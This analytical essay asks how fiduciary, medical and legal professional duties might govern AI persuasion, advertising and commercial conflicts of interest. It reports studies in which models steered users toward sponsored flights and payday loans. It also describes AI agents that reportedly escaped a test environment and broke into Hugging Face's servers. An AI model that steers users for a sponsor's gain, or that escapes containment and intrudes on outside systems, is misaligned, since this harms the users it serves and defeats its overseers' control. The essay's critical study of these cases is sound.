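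The travel blog View from the Wing objects, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the models were only following instructions and that the study is no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers real customers. The second point is right, but the first hardly matters for a duty on companies, because the company writes the instructions. The study shows that most models will favor sponsored flights at the user's expense after only a mild instruction.

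Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The researchers found that small, undocumented choices in the grading software could change rates like these by tens of percentage points, but the general finding held after they fixed those problems.

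These experiments measured what models recommend, whereas *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people choose. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

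| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Average accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

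Position made little difference, but persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The warning and labels lowered that share by less than six points, which was not statistically significant. The stakes were small, and the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the others. People who had been persuaded were also about as willing as anyone else to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can easily redirect people, but not that this hurt them. A court applying fiduciary law could still take away the company's secret profit.

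### What the companies allow

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had expanded the test to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan by August, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, but not on the more expensive ones. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems from the model, are labelled, and appear under the answer without influencing it. OpenAI chooses them based partly on advertisers' bids and partly on what the user is discussing, and may also use past chats and memories if personalisation is on. The page also says, "We don't optimize for time spent."

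OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, keep ads out of conversations that reveal serious financial hardship, grief or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. In the United States, approved companies may advertise personal loans and investment services case by case. An American who asks about retirement savings could therefore see a brokerage ad under the answer.

Google puts advertising closer to the advice. In May 2026, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. When AI Mode lists recommendations, such as language apps for a trip, the list can include a sponsored product with a label. The ad includes what Google calls an "independent" explanation, written by its Gemini model. Booking and Expedia will also be able to put special offers into AI-assisted trip planning.

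Google is also moving toward ads in the separate Gemini app. In January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind said there were no plans for ads in it, but another executive later told *Wired* that the company was "not ruling them out", according to Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini*. By December Google DeepMind was seeking an engineering director to develop them. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that the listing described matching ads to context from several messages in a chat.

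Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out ads in Claude, including sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that users did not ask for. It argues that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would give Anthropic a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic benefits from this contrast with its competitors, but the argument is sound, because a company that sells ad space under each answer earns more when there are more answers.

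Amazon's position is less clear. Its Alexa for Shopping agent, launched in May 2026, recommends and buys products. Genasci Smith and colleagues say Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products and advertising relationships against the alternatives.

If Salvi and colleagues' results carry over, the wording of a recommendation matters more than its position on the page. OpenAI's separation of ads from answers would then protect users better than letting the model help write the ads, though users have only OpenAI's assurance that the separation works.

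### One hotel booking

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose four obligations for companies whose agents act for users. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a hotel room. One hotel charges $220 and pays the agent's company a $30 commission. Another charges $180 for an equally good room and pays no commission. If the agent books the first hotel, the traveller pays $40 more and the company gains $30.

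Under the proposal, the company would have to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's choice, including the commission. It also could not let the agent steer the traveller toward its own products or its partners' in ways that "materially undermine the user's interests". The extra $40 buys the traveller nothing, so the agent should book the cheaper room. The word "materially" weakens the rule, though, because the company could say that $40 is too little to matter, an excuse that would not allow a trustee to keep the $30.

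The company could use data from the task only to carry out the traveller's instructions, unless the traveller gave informed consent to another use. If the agent had old receipts showing that the traveller had often paid $250 a night, the company could not use them to work out how much overcharging the traveller would tolerate. If this rule covered chatbots as well as agents, OpenAI would also need informed consent for its practice of choosing ads based on the current conversation.

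Finally, the agent would need the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas that the law would list, such as financial services. An ordinary hotel booking probably would not need approval, so the agent could complete it without the traveller seeing either price.

That is one reason disclosure alone would not protect the traveller. A notice saying "we may earn commission from this hotel" does not reveal that an equal room costs $180, and Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users may never see the options an agent rejected. Full disclosure would mean telling the traveller that the same room is available for $40 less and that the company would earn nothing from that booking. Few people would choose the expensive room after reading that, so the company would gain little by recommending it. Vaguer warnings protect people much less, judging by the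 book experiment and by earlier studies in which human advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict.

### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Lange's approach is stricter. A company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, which means keeping the interest from affecting its judgment. If it can't do that either, it must stop the activity that creates the conflict.

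The hotel company can eliminate its conflict by refusing commissions, so Lange's rule would not let it keep the $30 and merely disclose it. Passing the $30 on to the traveller would still leave the room $10 too expensive, at $190. If both hotels paid commission at the same rate, about 13.6%, the company would earn $30 from the expensive room and about $24.50 from the cheap one, so it would still prefer the expensive one. A flat fee from every hotel, or from the traveller, would remove the reason to favour either, but the company would still gain from any booking, even if the traveller would do better to stay with a friend.

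If the company could not change how hotels pay, Lange would neutralise the conflict by separating the staff responsible for commercial targets from those who design the agent's behaviour, and by having independent reviewers examine its training and testing. Lange would also have the company record its reasons for each decision and make someone answerable for it. The reviewers could run the same thousand requests with and without the commission to see whether the agent's bookings changed. They would also need to check the questions the agent asked, since those can favour a hotel before the agent ranks any.

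Telling a model to be loyal does not reliably neutralise a conflict of interest. Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest but let them keep the sponsorship information. Many recommended the expensive flight less often but did not stop. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than before, in some cases over 90% of the time. Deleting the sponsorship instruction would be safer.

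If none of this worked, the company would have to cease either taking commissions or choosing hotels for people.

### Whether engagement can be separated from training

Lange thinks conflicts of interest are harder to neutralise in AI assistants than in financial advice. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but an assistant's engagement metric is closely tied to what the developer optimises, and the two are hard to separate with current methods.

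The contrast with human advisers is not convincing. Commissions usually bias an adviser's judgment without the adviser noticing, as Cain and Banker argued, and nobody can rerun the same meeting without the commission. But when a model's bias comes from its instructions, researchers can remove them and rerun the conversation. Such a bias can also be easy to counteract. Maier and colleagues found that the rate of sponsored recommendations from the open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table.

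Lange's argument about training is stronger. A bias from training is part of the model, and there is no unbiased copy to compare it with unless the developer trains one. Even if a developer leaves time spent and return visits out of the training signal, it will probably still use ratings, which reward flattery, and flattery may bring people back. The developer could also test two versions of a model on the public and release the one that kept more users, so that engagement shaped the product without being used in training.

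Lange cites no experiment in which a developer tried and failed to separate the two, so the claim describes current commercial practice better than a technical limit. A developer could stop using retention in training and in deciding what to release. That would satisfy even the demand to cease the conflicted activity, which is optimising for engagement, not offering an assistant. Sycophancy would remain, and by Lange's test it starts as a failure of care. But developers have known about it for years, and a developer that tolerates it to keep users is being disloyal.

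### Subscriptions and competition

Companies can reply that they don't need a legal duty if their customers pay them directly. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, and says that when someone asks about running shoes or mortgages, "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". This overstates the case, because a company that sells subscriptions wants people to renew them, and a flattering assistant might make them more likely to. But the conflict is weaker than under advertising, because with a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of conversation uses the company's computing power and brings in no extra revenue.

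Paying does not always provide this protection, however, since OpenAI's Go subscribers still see ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features, so the conflict falls mainly on people who can't or won't pay more. Companies can also change their policies. Anthropic promises only to be open about its reasons if it reconsiders, and in less than a year Google went from having no plans for ads in Gemini to recruiting someone to build them.

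Competition might help in other ways. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes that general assistants stay neutral between sellers, and that sellers who want a persuasive agent should run their own and say so. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* suggests that non-profits could offer agents that resist hidden kickbacks. A traveller could then check a commercial agent's choice against a loyal one's. Maier and colleagues also put some hope in price-comparison sites and in teaching people to ask for tables.

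All of this depends on people suspecting a problem, and most of the readers in the book experiment noticed nothing. They were also more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search engine, so a company that steers its customers will not necessarily lose them to a more loyal competitor. Asking for a table worked because the models had information on both flights. It would not have revealed a cheaper flight that the company had left out of the search results.

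Comparing products also doesn't help someone who should not buy any of them. Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and then had a user describe being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials. A comparison table would only have helped the user find the cheapest of several bad loans. Erickson would require a platform funded by such lenders to disclose the funding, and thinks an assistant may decline to answer when a conflict is harmful enough. Loyalty would also require advising the user on what to do instead of borrowing, which neither disclosure nor refusal does.

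## Medical codes, and proposals to make AI development a profession

A surgeon who earns money by operating must still tell a patient when an operation is unnecessary, and the patient usually can't check the advice. Medicine therefore has long experience with persuaders who know more than their listeners and have something to gain. Some scholars want to borrow its methods and make AI development a licensed profession too.

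### Licences, codes and lawsuits

In the United States, nobody may practise medicine without a licence from a state medical board. The boards require a medical degree, supervised training and examinations, and they can suspend or revoke a doctor's licence for misconduct.

The American Medical Association (AMA), a membership organisation, publishes the best-known professional code for doctors. The AMA can expel members who break the code but can't stop them from practising. Medical boards and courts often draw on the code when they decide what doctors owe their patients, so its force goes beyond the threat of expulsion.

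Harmed patients can also sue for malpractice. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, explains how these cases differ from ordinary claims of carelessness. Normally a jury decides what a reasonable person would have done, and it may conclude that a whole industry's habits are careless. In a malpractice case, the jury may ask only whether the doctor departed from customary practice, and other doctors usually have to testify about what is customary. A minority approach can count as customary if it is respectable. Doctors can't escape these claims by having patients sign a waiver.

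So doctors largely set the standard by which juries judge them. Choi thinks this makes sense because some patients will die even when their doctors do everything right, and jurors who see only the bad result will blame someone too easily.

### Informed consent

Courts sometimes hold doctors to a stricter standard than professional custom. Doctors must get a patient's informed consent before treatment, meaning the patient agrees after learning what the treatment involves and what the alternatives are. In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a surgeon had operated on a 19-year-old's back without mentioning a roughly 1% risk of paralysis, and the patient became partly paralysed. The surgeon testified that such warnings might put patients off surgery they needed. The federal appeals court in Washington held that doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider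 important, even if other doctors usually don't mention it. About half the American states use this test, and most of the others ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

Under the AMA's code, doctors should explain the diagnosis, the purpose of the treatment they recommend, and the risks and benefits of every option, including doing nothing. An assistant that followed this rule would have told the traveller about the $180 hotel room, and would have discussed the option of not borrowing with the user who was steered toward a payday loan.

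Informed consent is harder to enforce than the duty of loyalty. A patient who sues over a missing warning must usually show that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment if warned, while a client whose adviser took a secret commission doesn't have to prove anything similar. But informed consent covers much more of what an adviser says.

Courts let doctors withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient. The *Canterbury* court refused to extend this exception to doctors who stay silent because the patient might decline treatment. The AMA's code is stricter and rejects withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in emergencies. Quintilian accepted lying to sick children for their own good. Doctors were once allowed to tell such lies, but now they mostly are not. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*,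 describes the AMA's first code, from 1847, as paternalistic and says that respect for patients' own choices grew only over time.

### Where advice becomes pressure

Informed consent does not require doctors to be neutral. Under the AMA's code, patients can expect their doctor to say which option seems best. A doctor may tell a smoker at every visit that cigarettes are killing him. This is persuasion, and most people would think less of a doctor who avoided it.

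Doctors may not steer a patient's decision by withholding information. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Women with diabetes had a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during delivery. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because she thought most women would then ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that the obstetrician should have told Montgomery about the risk. The obstetrician gained nothing by keeping quiet, so a ban on conflicts of interest would not have helped Montgomery.

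The code also limits when and how doctors may try to persuade. Under the code, selling health products from their offices can put undue pressure on patients, and doctors should not discuss politics with people under the emotional strain of serious illness. OpenAI keeps advertisements out of conversations about grief, but the AMA's rule on politics covers the doctor's own persuasion, paid or unpaid. A similar rule for AI models would stop a companion app from arguing for a political cause with a grieving widower.

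Choice of words is much harder to regulate. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the researchers described the results as chances of survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they described the same results as chances of death. Doctors were as easily swayed as patients. A doctor can therefore push a patient toward surgery using only true statements. A rule requiring both figures would help, and compliance would be easier to check in a chatbot's logs than in a consulting room.

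### Free lunches and prescriptions

The AMA's code forbids doctors to take payment for prescribing a company's drug. It also says they should refuse cash gifts of any size from companies with a direct interest in their recommendations. But the code allows small gifts, including educational ones, that directly benefit patients, and drug companies often buy doctors lunch at talks about a drug.

Federal law has required companies to report these payments since 2013. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues compared the reports with the prescriptions of nearly 280,000 doctors. Most of the payments were meals worth less than $20. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting the cholesterol drug Crestor had 18% higher odds of prescribing it over its rivals, and for the antidepressant Pristiq the odds were roughly double. The meals may not have caused this, since sales representatives may prefer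 to feed doctors who already like the drug. A 2021 review led by Aaron Mitchell covered 36 studies of payments and prescribing, and all of them found at least some positive association.

Few of these doctors would say that a free lunch had influenced them, which fits Cain and Banker's account of unnoticed bias. Payment size also made little difference to the AI models that Wu and colleagues tested. A code for AI assistants should probably ban small payments as well as large ones, rather than repeat medicine's mistake of tolerating free lunches.

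### How seldom boards act

Discipline is the weakest part of the medical system. The campaign group Public Citizen found that from 2017 to 2019, Kentucky's medical board took 2.29 serious disciplinary actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, while the District of Columbia's took 0.29. Kentucky's doctors are unlikely to be eight times worse than the District's, so much of the gap must come from how hard each board tries to discipline doctors.

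David Studdert and colleagues found that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims between 2005 and 2014. Surgeons face more claims than other doctors, which partly explains this concentration. In a later study, the same group found that over 90% of doctors with five or more paid claims were still practising, although medical boards could have looked these doctors up.

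Lawsuits don't make up for the low rate of discipline, because most victims never sue. A Harvard study of New York hospitals in the 1980s found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Discipline may be rare partly because strict entry requirements keep bad doctors out, but its rarity isn't evidence that a licence makes misconduct easy to catch.

### Chatbots that give health advice

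OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Medical boards have little power over this advice, because ChatGPT has no licence for them to revoke and OpenAI doesn't claim to practise medicine.

State legislators have mostly tried to stop AI systems from passing as clinicians. Since January 2026, California has forbidden companies to use words that suggest an AI system's advice comes from a licensed person. The state's health licensing boards can enforce this against developers and deployers. Since July 2025, Nevada has banned companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care.

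In August 2025, Illinois prohibited anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but may not let it make treatment decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

A Utah law from May 2025 comes closest to a duty of loyalty. Companies that offer mental health chatbots must tell users they are talking to AI, and may not target advertisements at them based on what they say.

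A ban on misleading titles does little to limit persuasion, because a chatbot can say that it isn't a doctor and then confidently recommend a supplement. Even the Illinois law has a gap, because a company can say that its general assistant offers conversation and not therapy, and depressed people will still talk to it.

### Prescriptions by AI in Utah

Utah has gone further and let an AI system do a small part of a doctor's job. The system, from the health company Doctronic, renews prescriptions that a human clinician has already written. In January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented the programme as the first state-approved one of its kind in the country. State and federal law would normally forbid such renewals, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*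 (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how Doctronic's prescription renewal system works. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4. Doctronic's doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the system sends anything, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its rules require it to call a clinician.

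Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it has malpractice insurance covering the AI, and that this holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. But insurance can't set the legal standard by itself, because it pays only once somebody is liable. A court would still have to decide whether to judge the system by doctors' customary practice or treat it as a faulty product. The policy does give the insurer a reason to watch for mistakes. The system has no licence for a board to suspend, but the state can end its agreement with Doctronic, which the company may fear more than a suspension.

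In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter of objection, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement late (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reported that the state declined the board's request to suspend the pilot. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether the system should be required to have access to patients' existing health records. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 doctors and medical students, asked the board to press for strong safeguards and supervision by doctors. The state still expanded the programme, and Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) lists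 pilots by three more companies by October.

From January to September, patients made 2,317 requests and Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600, according to figures the company gave the state. The company says its system agreed with doctors 97% of the time and caused no adverse events. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring, since even 600 renewals without harm would be consistent with a true rate of harm as high as about one in 200. A group of medicines needs 1,250 requests to pass both stages of review, so at most one group can have passed. Nearly all the experience so far therefore comes from a system that doctors were checking, unless Doctronic is using the lighter check it described to Fortune in January, which covers a random 10% after the first 250.

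Renewing a prescription involves very little persuasion because the patient already wants the drug. General assistants that talk people into or out of treatments don't need permission from any state.

### Licensing the engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would regulate the people who build AI systems as well as the companies that sell them. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would need suitable training, and a federal board would set technical and ethical standards, investigate complaints and punish violations, if necessary by revoking licences. People harmed by an engineer's bad work could sue for malpractice.

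Sharma's example of bad work is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19. Developers produced hundreds within months and some reached hospitals, but one review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use. Sharma thinks engineers would have been more careful if "basic errors" could have ended their careers.

For AI persuasion, the most useful part of the proposal is the power it would give engineers to refuse an order. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would make the care negligent. Similarly, if professional standards forbade training an assistant to keep lonely people talking, an engineer could refuse to do it. The employer could not give the job to someone else, because every licensed engineer would face the same rule.

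Sharma also wants one person to be responsible for the finished product. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. The American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer who seals a design is responsible for all of it. A similar rule would stop engineers at an AI company from blaming each other, though it wouldn't settle disputes between a developer and a deployer.

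Professionals can also owe duties to people who never hired them, as accountants do to some investors who rely on their work. Sharma would extend such duties to AI engineers. If a user asked an assistant to help mislead an elderly relative, the relative might then have a claim against the people who built the assistant, which fiduciary duties owed to the user would not provide.

A witness mentioned the idea at a Senate hearing in September 2024, according to Fordham. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers*, "I'm not sure it's feasible today."

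### Who should set the standard

Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, is less sure that courts should treat AI developers as professionals. Sharma thinks courts will refuse to judge engineers by professional custom unless the engineers are licensed. Choi replies that licences, degrees and codes of ethics are neither necessary nor enough, and that courts should look at the work itself. Under Choi's test, work is professional only if it depends on judgment because the science is uncertain, it often goes wrong for that reason, and society needs it anyway.

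AI development only partly fits this description. Developers choose a model's structure, training settings and data, often by trial and error. But once training begins, an algorithm adjusts the model automatically, and Choi thinks this leaves less to individual judgment than ordinary programming does. AI systems cause harm, from car crashes to fake pornography, but in 2024 Choi did not think society depended on them the way it depends on medicine.

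Choi compares AI to early aviation. In the 1930s, American legal authorities classed flying as an ultrahazardous activity, because aircraft were hard to control and few people relied on them. Operators had to pay for the damage from crashes even if they had been careful, a rule called strict liability. The rule faded as flying became safer and more common. Choi would start with strict liability for AI too. Later, courts could defer to professional custom where experts still disagreed, and require ordinary reasonable care where experts had settled on basic standards.

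AI has become much more common since Choi wrote, but that doesn't make it essential. A bigger problem is that strict liability suits persuasion badly, because an accident is harder to recognise than it is in aviation. If a woman changes her mind about her pension, for example, it is hard to say whether she has suffered one.

Professional custom would be a worse standard for persuasion than reasonable care, at least for now. If most developers accept some flattery as a result of training on users' ratings, a developer who does the same is following custom and may escape liability. A jury applying reasonable care could find the whole industry careless. According to a review of Choi's article in Jotwell, an online law journal, developers may face far greater liability under reasonable care, while a professional standard would give legal weight to AI ethics principles. Giving those principles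 legal weight is welcome only if they are better than the industry's habits.

Choi also notes that leading figures in the field have warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. It would be odd to trust an occupation to govern itself when many of its leaders doubt that it can.

### Four differences from medicine

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) recommends modelling a code for AI developers on medicine's because AI may affect society as much as medicine does. That potential effect is a good reason to want strict rules, but it doesn't show that medicine's rules would work for AI. Writing when at least 84 organisations and initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, Mittelstadt identifies four ways AI development differs from medicine.

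Doctors share the aim of patient health, and the law makes them put it first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their employers, customers and the people affected by their work often want different things. Doctors also have centuries of shared norms, which they have revised after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Developers come from many fields, work in large teams and may never meet anyone they harm.

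Medicine also has ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees and decisions about earlier cases. A developer who is told only that AI must be "fair" has to guess what that requires. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise, whereas someone expelled from a computing society can keep working.

Three of these differences look temporary, judging by the history of medicine and law. Sharma reports that in the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and Choi writes that medicine and law had little prestige when courts first developed malpractice. Doctors acquired their norms, methods and sanctions partly by becoming a profession, so AI developers need not have them before becoming one.

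The lack of a common aim is more serious. An engineer who trains a general assistant serves people who want a tutor, a salesman or a friend, and no single idea of good work covers them all. This is much less of a problem for a product with one purpose, such as a health assistant, whose users are in much the same position as patients. Licensing would therefore make most sense sector by sector. Mittelstadt is open to something similar and suggests starting with developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

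Mittelstadt also warns against blaming individuals for what their companies do. Dismissed American financial advisers found new jobs easily, which supports this warning. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath" for AI engineers, modelled on the one doctors take. But Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies that found codes had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. An oath with no board to enforce it would do even less, and would again leave the public relying on engineers' character.

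### Protecting patients or protecting jobs

Critics of licensing say it mostly protects the people who already have licences. Sharma accepts that this is sometimes true. American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Medical boards, on which doctors usually hold a majority, have also required doctors for work that others could do. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The court held that a board controlled by practising dentists could be exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervised it.

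Utah's doctors face the same suspicion, because a $4 renewal competes with a paid appointment. They may still be right about the danger, since a doctor who sees the patient can notice a problem that a short questionnaire misses. Doctronic has at least as much money at stake, so neither it nor the doctors should have the final say.

Sharma would give a federal AI board as many outsiders as practising engineers and let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the board's standards. She also wants the board to have enough money, unlike state medical boards, which she describes as "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded". These are sensible precautions, but the engineers on the board would probably come from the few companies that employ most of the experts. Sharma replies that a licence belongs to the engineer, who can leave and start a competitor. But the engineer would still have to pay for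 computing power, which is a much bigger obstacle than licensing.

### What a licence would have changed at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had done.

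The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

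Sharma's proposal would address this kind of dispute by letting engineers share information about serious risks outside their company. Licensed researchers could have relied on a rule, written by someone other than OpenAI, about what to tell an outside evaluator. A board could also have read the messages and decided who was right, which the public can't do from the two statements.

A licence might not have saved the researchers' jobs, however. American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and a doctor with a valid licence can still lose a hospital post. The researchers would have needed a separate law against retaliation. California has had one for frontier AI companies since January 2026, but it protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it probably doesn't cover reports to a non-profit evaluator. A licence could even have hurt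 the researchers, because a licensing board that agreed with OpenAI that they had mishandled secrets might have barred them from working anywhere in the industry.

The scheme might not have covered them. Sharma would exempt people who explore the technology in research labs, reasoning that they aren't building products for the public, and would let the board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. The exemption would be a serious gap for AI persuasion, because the people who test an assistant are often the first to learn that it flatters or steers its users. Without a licence, they would have no professional rule to cite if they wanted to tell someone outside the company.

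## Lawyers' codes, and the people on the receiving end of persuasion

Doctors' duties protect patients, and fiduciaries' duties protect beneficiaries. These duties do little to protect the people whom a patient or beneficiary wants to persuade. Quintilian's good orator was supposed to protect those people too, because his honesty served the judge and the city as well as his client.

Suppose a tenant two months behind on her rent asks an assistant for a letter persuading her landlord to let her stay. The assistant owes her loyalty, and the landlord is a third party. A loyal assistant could be more dangerous to him than a careless one, because it would look for whatever argument worked. The problem is larger when a campaign asks for messages to thousands of voters.

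Lawyers persuade people on behalf of clients, so their codes have long had to address persuasion. Every American state bases its code at least partly on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, written by the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. A lawyer who breaks their state's code can lose their licence. ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024) reprints the Model Rules with the ABA's comments.

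### What a lawyer owes the client

Suppose the tenant fell behind because she lost her job, but she wants the letter to say she was in hospital. Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to use independent judgment and give candid advice, even when the client won't like it. A lawyer would probably warn her that the landlord may ask for proof, and that he won't believe anything else she says if he catches her lying. The lawyer may also raise moral considerations, including the effect on other people. An assistant that followed this rule would not flatter the tenant by praising her plan. Its advice would also protect the landlord, though the tenant has no self-interested reason to be honest if the lie is likely to succeed.

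Rule 1.7 covers conflicts of interest. A lawyer normally may not act against a current client, or take a case if some other interest, including the lawyer's own, is likely to weaken the work. Clients can agree in writing to some conflicts, but not to having one lawyer argue both sides of a lawsuit.

AI companies could not follow this rule literally, because the landlord may ask the same assistant how to answer the tenant's letter, and the company would be helping both of them without knowing it. But the rule exists mainly to stop lawyers from misusing a client's secrets or giving a client less than their full effort. A company could prevent both problems by keeping the two conversations separate and having no stake in who wins. It would fail to do so if the assistant went easier on the landlord because he had an expensive business account.

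### What a lawyer owes everyone else

Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement to a court or offering evidence they know is false. If a lawyer learns that a client has given false evidence on an important point, the lawyer must first urge the client to correct it. If that fails, the lawyer may have to tell the judge, even though this reveals the client's secret. Lawyers must also point out binding legal decisions that directly hurt their case if the other side misses them.

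Quintilian would let a good man mislead a judge for a good purpose, but rule 3.3 has no such exception, and a lawyer who did it could face discipline even if the cause was just. The rule is otherwise quite permissive. Lawyers may present one side and usually keep quiet about damaging facts. They may use evidence they only suspect is false, and the ABA tells them to resolve doubts about it in the client's favour, although they can't ignore an obvious falsehood. A defence lawyer may try to get a guilty client acquitted by making the prosecution prove every part of its case, but not by lying.

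The rules also stop lawyers from using their own reputation as an argument. Under rule 3.4, a lawyer at trial may not give a personal opinion on whether the cause is just or a witness is honest. Quintilian thought a good man's character gave his words extra weight, and this rule stops lawyers from relying on that at trial. A similar rule would be useful for AI agents that negotiate for people. If the tenant's agent said it had examined her situation and found her request fair, the landlord might mistake an advocate's argument for a neutral assessment.

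States disagree about when the duty to the court overrides a client's secrets. The ABA's rule requires lawyers to correct their own important false statements even if this reveals a confidence. The D.C. Bar's version makes an exception when the correction would reveal protected information. Developers who train AI agents to guard their users' secrets must also decide whether an agent should correct its own important false statements when doing so would reveal a secret.

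Outside court, rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements of material fact to anyone while representing a client. It permits some bluffing, because negotiators don't usually treat an opening position as a fact. The Bar Association of San Francisco thinks a lawyer may probably say "My client's not going to pay more than $100" but may not invent an eyewitness. Silence can also count as a false statement. Todd, writing for the D.C. Bar, gives the example of a lawyer who negotiates without telling the other side that the client has died.

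Under this rule, a lawyer could not put the hospital story in the tenant's letter, but could leave out that she had also paid late last year and could offer less than she was willing to pay.

Landlords often have no lawyer. Under rule 4.3, a lawyer dealing with such a person may not pretend to be neutral and must try to clear up any misunderstanding about whose side the lawyer is on. If the person's interests may conflict with the client's, the only legal advice the lawyer may give is to get a lawyer. An agent that followed this rule would tell the landlord it was working for the tenant and would not answer his questions about his rights.

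The Model Rules offer less protection to voters. A lawyer who speaks for a client at an official legislative hearing must disclose that they are representing someone, but no equivalent rule covers messages to the public. Rule 4.1 still prohibits a lawyer who writes such a message for a client from lying, but it doesn't require the lawyer to name the client.

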